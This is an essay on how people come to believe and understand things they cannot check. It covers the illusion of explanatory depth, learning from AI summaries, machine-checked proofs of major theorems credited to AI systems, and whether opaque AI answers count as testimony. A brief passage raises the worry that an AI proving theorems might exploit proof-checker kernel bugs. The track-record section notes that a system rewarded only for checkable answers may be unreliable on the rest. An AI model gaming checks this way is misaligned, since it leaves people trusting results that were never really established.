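Poor understanding would do less harm if people recognised it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people systematically overrate how well they understand the way things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers,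 and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they tried to answer a question that tested their understanding of the mechanism. They then read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain than before. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the psychologist Steven Sloman put the average first rating at around the middle of the scale. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, of facts such as national capitals, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. General overconfidence therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

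One possible cause is that "how it works" is ambiguous. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. People may therefore mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing its mechanism. The man with G6PD deficiency may feel that he understands his doctor's warning because he knows how to act on it.

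The usual interpretation of the experiment is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of zips when they try to explain how zips work. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* gives a reason to doubt this. In three preregistered studies, people who had tried to explain one thing reported knowing less about quite different things. Trying to explain how a zip works, for instance, made them less confident that they knew how snow forms. Perhaps failing at any explanation makes people more modest about their knowledge in general. If so, the drop in someone's rating of her knowledge of zips doesn't measure exactly how much she had overrated it.

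Comparing people's claims with a test is therefore useful. An international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, asked people whether they could explain several topics, then had them pick the definition and the explanation most widely accepted by scientists from three options each. Over 70% said they could explain climate change, but only 41% could identify the right answers. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, where at least 63% could identify them. People were least likely to say they could explain what makes medical drugs effective, with a little over 40% saying so.

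### Does it help to hear that scientists understand?

People who rely on experts might also mistake the experts' understanding for their own. The Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too* describes four online experiments in which Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this in 2016 with nearly 700 participants. The participants read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, with no explanation of how they worked. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not. Everyone then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

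| Experiment | Participants | Scientists understand it | They understand it but it is a government secret | Scientists do not understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | | 1.79 |
| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | | 1.90 |

In the third experiment, with 244 people, Sloman and Rabb described some phenomena as easy to understand and others as hard. They wanted to test whether participants were rating how understandable a phenomenon was or were embarrassed to admit that they did not follow something simple. The descriptions did not change the effect. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan later found the effect in China too, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*.

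These differences are small. Even people who read that scientists understood the rock rated their own understanding near the bottom of the scale, so they mostly knew they did not understand it.

Sloman and Rabb also had no group that heard nothing about scientists. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* added one, in three experiments with 1,080 participants. People rated their own understanding lower when they heard that experts did not understand something than when they heard nothing. Hearing that experts did understand it made no difference.

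This changes what the original result means. People may assume from the start that somebody understands a thing, and lose confidence in their own understanding when they learn that nobody does. Learning that scientists understand it does not seem to make people feel that they understand it better. The loss of confidence is fairly sensible, since a thing that baffles scientists is probably harder than it looks. The initial assumption may still inflate everyone's ratings of their own understanding, but these experiments can't show that.

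People who overrate their understanding may also give experts too little credit, which would undermine Hardwig's advice in practice. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* tested this with claims such as that trade with China makes most Americans better off. According to PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion*, participants said how much they agreed and then saw what either economists or the general public thought. Overall, the economists' opinions did not change participants' views more than the public's did. Participants became more receptive to the economists when they had tried to explain the issue and discovered gaps in their knowledge.

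### Learning from AI summaries

In seven experiments published in 2025, with 10,462 participants, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from a chatbot's explanations with learning from an ordinary web search. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few. In one, 1,104 people learned about planting a vegetable garden from either ChatGPT or Google, then had to advise a friend on it. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more similar from person to person.

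The difference remained in a second experiment, in which Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, so it probably didn't arise only because Google had shown people a wider range of facts. It also remained when both groups used Google and one read its AI Overview. Adding links to ChatGPT's answers did not help. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on any.

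Melumad and Yun measured what people wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what they understood, and they paid participants the same however good the advice was. Their results are also poor evidence for an illusion, because the people who read AI summaries reported learning fewer new things, so they had apparently noticed that they learned less.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared how well people felt they understood something with how well they actually did. They assigned 85 people, most of them students, to a standard chatbot or to one of three versions that made them do more of the work. Each person used the chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Participants rated their own understanding, and a researcher marked their written answers. People who used the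 standard chatbot felt they understood well but learned the least. Those whose chatbot gave hints and held back the solution learned the most. Felt and actual understanding matched best among those who had to explain each answer back in their own words, as one might expect from Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. With only about 21 people in each group, these comparisons are suggestive at best.

Experience may correct some of the overconfidence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students in the control group predicted that AI would raise their own test scores by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students in the treated group, most of whom had used AI in an earlier session, predicted 3.0 points. But a student who correctly judges that AI has done little to raise her scores can still be wrong about whether she has understood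 a particular answer.

Explanations can make it harder for people to judge how well they understand something. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that users rated their own understanding an average of 0.35 higher when a language model added a written explanation to charts of how an AI system had reached a decision. Their trust also rose. These self-ratings do not show whether the users' understanding improved.

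*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied whether people accepted wrong answers from an AI. Those who knew the solution to a problem could check the AI's answer without an explanation. Those who thought they might be able to solve it with more time were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when they also saw a short account of where it came from. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with an explanation than with the answer alone. One kind of explanation that helped them gave the case against the answer as well as the case for it.

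## Believing a theorem whose proof you have not followed

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. A child can understand it, but nobody has checked the whole proof by hand, because Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved it in 1976, used a computer for much of the work. Someone who believes the theorem on their word understands what she believes and takes only the grounds on trust. She is better off than the patient who must avoid primaquine, who had only a vague idea of what his doctor was telling him.

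### Does a computer proof make mathematics empirical?

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and took the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer established that a map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. All maps smaller than this one do, so it does too, which contradicts the supposition. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts a speech Haken gave in Helsinki two years later, in which he said that the computer could have printed every step, perhaps on 30,000 pages, and asked who would have wanted to see them.

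Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a new kind of mathematics. Mathematicians can check that each step of a traditional proof follows from the ones before, but they could not check the computer's part of this proof that way. They believed it because a computer program had produced a certain result, and Tymoczko thought that physicists have the same sort of reason for believing the result of an experiment. If the theorem counts as proved, then mathematicians know at least one theorem empirically, that is, partly from experience.

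Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius. Simon first publishes proofs that his colleagues can check. Later he announces that some of his proofs are too long to print, but he has verified them himself. The other Martians trust him and accept these results under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought this was no longer mathematics as we know it. An appeal to a computer has the same form and differs mainly in that people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

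But people need evidence of reliability for long traditional proofs too. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps, and at each step there is one chance in 10,000 of a mistake that a careful reader overlooks. The chance that she has overlooked at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

She would be unwise to rely on such a proof until others had read it and agreed with her, and she also learns of their agreement from experience.

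Burge's *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) extends his theory of trusting speakers to machines. He argues that an intelligible message from a computer can have its rational source in the people who used their reason to design and program the machine. A reader may therefore accept the computer's result unless she has grounds for doubt. In Burge's view, she could even know the theorem independently of experience, although nobody had followed the whole proof.

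Burge could no longer give this reply after he changed his mind about the role of perception. By his revised standard, the reader's warrant for the four colour theorem is empirical, if only barely. But so is the warrant of a schoolboy who believes Pythagoras's theorem because his teacher told him, so Tymoczko cannot use this point to show that relying on a computer is different. The schoolboy could still work through a proof and stop depending on his teacher. Nobody has worked through a proof of the four colour theorem without depending on a computer, so this part of Tymoczko's argument survives.

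### What a proof checker establishes

Mathematicians can now have a computer check an entire proof. In a formal proof, every step goes back to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write such proofs use Lean, a language for stating definitions, theorems and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, which anyone may use to prove others. Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

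A check in Lean works roughly like this:

1. Somebody writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, which Lean expands into elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic.
4. If every step passes, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions.

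The kernel cannot detect that a statement differs from the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes, in Lean, that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement is false, though it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

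A slip that makes the statement false is harmless, because nobody can prove it. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If a typing error required $n$ to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would be trivially true and the proof assistant Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, warns that a proof assistant will certify a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem.

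An expert can spot the mistake about Fermat at a glance, but many statements depend on long chains of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib. The company Axiom had its AI prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. A wrong definition of one group would presumably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

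Sometimes a paper's Lean code does not cover its main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture of Lech's that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result because the paper came with Lean code would be making the same kind of mistake as Swansea council, which took a correct Welsh sentence about something else for the translation it needed.

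So a reader can rely on Lean without knowing why a theorem is true, but somebody has to understand what the statement means, down to its definitions. A machine can more easily settle Buzzard's other questions, which are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement it is supposed to prove, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

### Navier–Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that it can. The proof allows a smooth external force to act on the fluid. Gamburd reports that some ten thousand software agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that the result was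 a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Lean version took another 17 hours.

Gamburd wrote soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the text in full. By October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen had studied it closely enough to compare it with the code. According to Torres's summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof is still enough to establish the theorem. But someone who studies the 166 pages to learn why the theorem is true cannot assume that Lean has checked the argument she is reading.

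It is also unclear whether people wanted a theorem with an external force. The official prize problem allows one, but a fluid that breaks down without one is more surprising. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a proof of the unforced case, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof's strategy as broadly clear. A computer constructs an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and a further argument shows that an exact solution exists nearby. He adds that somebody still needs to write the proof up properly.

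In August, Alpöge and Buckmaster had reached an earlier result on fluids with the help of AI, and Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. He could do so only because he understood them himself. Such proofs may still be hard to explain to other people, since Tao is one of the best-prepared listeners in the world on this subject.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

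The Riemann hypothesis is about a function that begins as an infinite sum,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum converges only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. Its zeros are the values of $s$ at which it equals 0. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on have real part ½. These other zeros matter because they determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the corresponding claim about a family of related functions.

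On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge at first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

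Mathematicians checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after going through all of Buzzard's questions. The theorem was unlikely to be misstated, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

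One of those checkers was new. People had found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and some worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he had never seen an AI do this unless told to, but he wrote the new checker anyway, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Burge's 1998 account does not fit this behaviour very well. On that account, people accept an intelligible message because they have no reason to doubt it. The people who checked the proof had reasons for doubt, such as the recent bugs, and they answered them with a great deal of evidence about programs and machines, the kind Tymoczko had in mind. A number theorist who read the joint statement on 21 November knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

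The listener did not know why the theorem was true. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians have since worked out the broad strategy, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* maps. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½ would make certain sums over the primes large. The hard part of the proof shows that these sums stay small over long enough ranges, so there is no such zero. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line, so there are none to the left either.

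The hard part of the proof is still difficult to read. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written with the help of three AI systems, is a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof at a small fraction of its length. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that builds on all this work.

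| Version | Length | Is it complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude, 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft, 22 November | 265 pages | No, it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright |
| Sernau and colleagues, 25 November | 76,000 lines of Lean, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Yes |
| Holtz, 2 December | A short paper | No, it does not derive a key arithmetic bound |

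The proof has two complete versions, both written in code. The two versions in ordinary mathematical prose leave out part of the hard estimate. Mathematicians are clearly interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

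William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are valuable largely because they help people understand. He thought the controversy over the four colour theorem arose mainly because people wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

Thurston had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because they thought he was leaving little for anyone else to prove. His papers did not explain the way of thinking that had led him to his theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others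 think as he did.

Park illustrates the difference between checking and understanding with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. You can add them one at a time and get 5,050, and a second person can confirm that you made no mistake. Or you can write the numbers in a row, with the same numbers in reverse order underneath. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so twice the sum is 10,100. Someone who sees this can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 almost at once, which is the sort of ability Hills requires for understanding. Someone who only added the numbers would have to start again.

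De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof: a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can use and pass on. They argue that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer about Navier–Stokes but not yet a solution. In the past, nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so a proof was also good evidence that somebody understood. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests that because a proof is no longer good evidence of understanding, universities should credit good explanations as they have credited proofs.

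De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge the opposite problem. Thurston's own work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight, but Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained in 1993 that his proofs were incomplete and that this slowed other people's work. Mathematicians also find it hard to build on an argument they admire but cannot quite confirm.

### What a bare certificate is worth

Hales values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. Once a theorem is in Mathlib, anyone can cite it in a new proof without knowing its original proof. On this view, a certified theorem is a full gain in knowledge, and a better explanation would be a further gain.

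The generalized Riemann hypothesis is a good example. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it never gives a wrong answer if the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians have proved many other results that assume the hypothesis. All those that depend only on what Alpöge proved became theorems along with it, as happened with Fermat's conjecture, and nobody had to read his code. To use the hypothesis this way, a mathematician needs to understand its statement but not why it is true.

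Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, sides with Thurston and argues that a result nobody understands is practically a sealed box, because people who use a theorem must know what its conditions mean, when they hold and what the conclusion says. But number theorists knew all of this about the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. Srivastava also holds that an unreadable proof does not yet give the community knowledge in the full sense, which makes understanding part of knowledge by definition. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, separate knowledge from understanding more clearly. Once the proof passed its checks, mathematicians could publicly justify accepting the theorem, but they still had to work out which of the proof's ideas mattered and where else those might lead.

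Srivastava's argument is better in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem. Very little depended on the theorem itself, and Andrew Wiles's proof matters mainly because it showed the power of modularity, a body of ideas that now organizes much of number theory. If a machine had produced an opaque proof in 1990, mathematicians would have learned that Fermat was right but would still have had to discover those ideas.

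The same is true of Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026) pointed out, five days before OpenAI's announcement, that an answer would not radically change how people forecast the weather, since engineers and meteorologists already know from experience how well their methods work. He hoped that the search for an answer would set up the next round of progress, and feared that an AI solution could spoil the problem for that purpose. That outcome would resemble what happened with foliations, though it is too early to tell whether mathematicians will abandon the subject. So the value of knowing only that a result is true varies a great deal. Other results depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of the value of Fermat and Navier–Stokes lay in what people hoped to learn while working on them.

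A certificate can also help people who want to understand a proof. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Anyone who studies Masullo's draft may spend months on an argument that fails, whereas a reader of Alpöge's proof, or of Sernau's shorter one, knows that the argument works. She is also better placed than Lacan's readers, who had only his reputation as evidence that there was something to understand. But the certificate does not guarantee that she will find a simple idea that makes the theorem seem natural. Mathematicians have been looking for such an idea behind the four colour theorem for fifty years.

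## Believing a superhuman answer that no human can understand

A number theorist who believes the Riemann hypothesis because a proof checker accepted the proof understands the hypothesis, even if she doesn't understand the proof. AI systems may also give answers that nobody can understand, because the answers use concepts that no human has. People could learn some of these concepts with time and good teaching, but others might be impossible for any human to learn.

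Suppose a water company trains an AI system on years of readings from a city's pipes, and the system sends an engineer two reports. The first is "The pipe under Mill Street is thrummy." "Thrummy" stands for a pattern in the sound of the water during the weeks before a pipe splits. No engineer has noticed the pattern, and it has no short description, but someone who listened to a few hundred recordings could learn to hear it.

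The second report is "The city's network is quorled." Whether a network is quorled depends on how several thousand pressure readings vary together. No human could hold enough of those readings in mind to recognise a quorled network or see why one network is quorled and another is not. The engineer has never come across either word, and the reports come without explanations.

There is some evidence that AI systems rely on concepts people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. So the network seems to play well by using something other than the concepts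 in chess books. People might still be able to learn what it uses, so this is better evidence for concepts like "thrummy" than for concepts like "quorled".

### What the engineer believes

On Sperber's theory, the engineer can believe both reports reflectively. She accepts as plain fact that the system, which is usually right, reported that the pipe is "thrummy", though she doesn't know what the word means. If she learns to hear the pattern, she can drop the quotation marks, like a child who gets used to negative numbers. She can never drop them from "quorled", because no human can understand it. She is like a Christian who thinks that only God understands the Trinity, except that she relies on a machine. On the first morning, she cannot tell that the two words differ in this way.

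Recanati would say that she believes exactly what the system reported, provided that it has a concept for her to borrow. His Groundedness Thesis requires that somebody have the concept without borrowing it, and in this case only the system could have it that way. With ordinary words, a language model might be borrowing from the people who wrote its training text. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly argues that such models inherit the products of human testimony without becoming testifiers. But nobody has written about thrummy pipes, so the system cannot have inherited that word from anyone.

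The engineers could investigate whether the system has a concept even if they don't understand it. They could show a second AI system some of the networks that the first one calls quorled, and see whether the two agree on which new networks are quorled. If they do, the word probably refers to something.

Recanati's condition may also be too strict. People who knew nothing about smoke could coin a word for whatever usually set off a smoke alarm, and the word would refer to smoke even though the alarm has no concepts. Similarly, the engineer could use "thrummy" for whatever condition the pipes in the system's reports share, and she would then have her own thin concept of it. This works only if the pipes do share a condition. If the system applies "quorled" to networks with nothing in common, the word is empty, like the guru's "alpha-enlightened".

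Greenberg's example of Newton suggests that perhaps nobody, not even the system, has to have mastered the concept. A thinker can be answerable to a standard she can't meet, and Greenberg's argument doesn't require that she could ever come to meet it. The content of her belief then depends on whether anything, such as the state of the pipes, makes some uses of the word right and others wrong. It may not matter to that content that people could learn "thrummy" but not "quorled".

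A belief with a definite content may still lack warrant. Burge's Acceptance Principle covers only messages intelligible to the listener. The engineer knows that "thrummy" describes a pipe, which is more than the lorry driver got from the Welsh sign, but that is probably not enough to make the report intelligible to her. Burge's remarks about computers do not help her much either, because he traced a computer's messages to the reason of the people who designed and programmed it, and nobody at the water company worked out when a network is quorled. So she has no warrant of this kind for the content of either report. She may still know that the system's sentences are true, if she has good enough evidence about the system.

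| | "The pipe is thrummy" | "The network is quorled" |
|---|---|---|
| Sperber | A reflective belief that may become a plain fact | A reflective belief for good |
| Recanati | A definite belief if the system has the concept | The same |
| Greenberg | Perhaps a definite belief even if nobody has mastered the concept | The same |
| Burge's Acceptance Principle | No warrant for the content until she learns the concept | No warrant for the content |
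| Knowing that the sentence is true | Possible, with good evidence about the system | The same |

The engineer can get more from each report by asking what follows from it. She fully understands "The pipe will probably split within a month" and can act on it. She might also learn a dozen consequences of a network being quorled, such as which valves to leave alone. She would then be more like Burge's patient, who had many true beliefs about arthritis without mastering the concept. But she would still need the system to tell her which networks are quorled.

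### Can a machine testify?

Some philosophers would say that the system has not told the engineer anything. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds three common assumptions behind this view: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to praise and blame for what she says, and must be someone we can trust, not merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", though she allows that passengers may reasonably believe them.

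Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that express a claim, are produced and delivered without direct human involvement, and strike the listener as similar to what a person would say. Both of the engineer's reports could qualify, if the new words express anything.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue for the stronger conclusion that machines cannot assert claims, and that a machine's "assertions" give us no reason to believe anything unless some person accepts responsibility for them. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire does not really mean it, because he does not see that he ought to grab his favourite toy and run. They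 add that nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything.

This last step goes too far. Smoke gives us a reason to believe there is a fire even though nobody accepts responsibility for the smoke. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that smoke is evidence, not an assertion, but then the engineer can treat the system's reports as evidence too. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, takes roughly this view of learning algorithms. If Google Maps shows a traffic jam on his usual road home, he thinks he is justified in believing it and taking another route, as he would be with any reliable instrument.

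Other arguments against machine assertion rely on different requirements. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They think a language model that has had only its initial training fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable it to meet the first, but it will still fail the second.

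*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) starts from the idea that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker respects her listener by taking account of what he is trying to find out, and he owes her respect in return. Almotahari argues that we owe language models no such respect, so they cannot cooperate with us and therefore cannot assert anything. He thinks this raises doubt about whether they know what words mean. He also discusses an objection from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Passengers learn the same thing from either announcement, in what seems to be the same way.

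Several papers propose compromises. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers the objections to chatbot assertion serious but not decisive, and proposes treating chatbots as "proto-assertors". DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, holds that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but never a credible testifier of the standard kind. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, prefers not to change the definition of testimony. He suggests modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists use analogies, and noting where the comparison fails.

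Whether an AI system is testifying is the most contested question about AI testimony, but it matters less for superhuman answers than for ordinary ones. For an ordinary answer, it affects how much evidence a listener needs. If the system is testifying, an anti-reductionist can let her believe it without checking its reliability, but if it is more like a clock, she needs some reason to think it works. The engineer needs such a reason in either case, because she does not understand the reports.

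The doubt about meaning matters more, because it affects whether she has anything to borrow. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that language models form beliefs or represent the world. On their account, a model takes a random walk through likely continuations of a text, and its output matches the facts only by coincidence or because something outside the model constrains it. If that were true of the water company's system, it would have no concept of a quorled network. But this system learned from pipes as well as text, and the company can constrain it further by comparing its reports with what the pipes do. The philosopher Quentin Ruyant regards chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe, but he limits this claim to systems that do not learn directly from the world, as *Grounding Without Corrective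 Control* explains.

### What honesty leaves open

Knowing that the system is honest would help the engineer, but less than she might hope. An honest system reports what it believes, if it has beliefs, but it may still be wrong, for example because half the sensors in the north of the city have drifted. Its developers could make it perfectly honest without making it any better at finding out about pipes.

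Even an honest and accurate report can mislead a listener who misunderstands it. The engineer might guess that a thrummy pipe hums loudly. If she then drives to Mill Street and hears almost nothing, she may decide that the system has made a mistake, when the pattern is actually very faint.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts a similar case with a real language model. Researchers gave the model a new word and trained it to respond to the word with single-sentence answers. When they asked the model about the word, it offered "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" then made the model's answers much shorter, even though the synonym looks like nonsense.

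*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) calls such words "machine-only synonyms" and tests them by substitution. If the supposed synonym affects the model in the same way as the new word, the model's description of the new word was accurate in that respect. "Lack" passed this kind of test, yet anyone who took it in its ordinary sense would have misunderstood. A model can evidently use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way without any intention to deceive. The experiment does not show that models have concepts we cannot learn, because the concept involved was simple.

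### What a track record leaves open

The engineer's best evidence is the system's record. Suppose it predicted whether each of 1,000 pipes would split within a month and was right about 990. She can be confident about its next prediction of this kind. It is less clear how much the record supports "The network is quorled", which nobody can check by digging up a pipe.

Compare two hypotheses. According to the first, $G$, the system is accurate in general. According to the second, $C$, it is equally accurate about things people can check but unreliable about everything else. Call the record $R$. By Bayes's theorem,

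$$\frac{P(G \mid R)}{P(C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid G)}{P(R \mid C)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(C)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(C)},$$

because both hypotheses make the record equally likely. The record therefore does nothing to favour $G$ over $C$, and checking another million pipes would not change this. If the engineer prefers $G$, she needs some other reason, such as evidence that the system arrives at both kinds of answer in the same way. She should take $C$ especially seriously if the developers trained the system by rewarding answers they could check.

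Grindrod thinks we can justifiably believe Google Maps about traffic, but not the dating site eHarmony when it predicts that two people are well matched. One plausible reason is that drivers find out within minutes whether there was a traffic jam, while few couples ever learn whether they were as well matched as the site predicted.

The engineers can find ways to test some of the unchecked answers. If the system's answer is that quorled networks have twice as many bursts as others, they can count the bursts over the next few years. They can also mix questions they can check with questions they can't, so that the system can't distinguish them. If it does well on the questions they can check, it is harder to explain why it would do badly on the others. Agreement between several systems is weaker evidence, because systems that learned from the same readings may share the same mistakes.

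Tanswell and Berg (2026), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that we cannot be confident that language models will keep working as expected in mathematics, however reliable they become. This is a good reason not to rely only on a model's past success. But mathematicians who have a formal proof need not rely on the model that wrote it, because a separate program can check the proof, whereas the engineer has no such program for "quorled".

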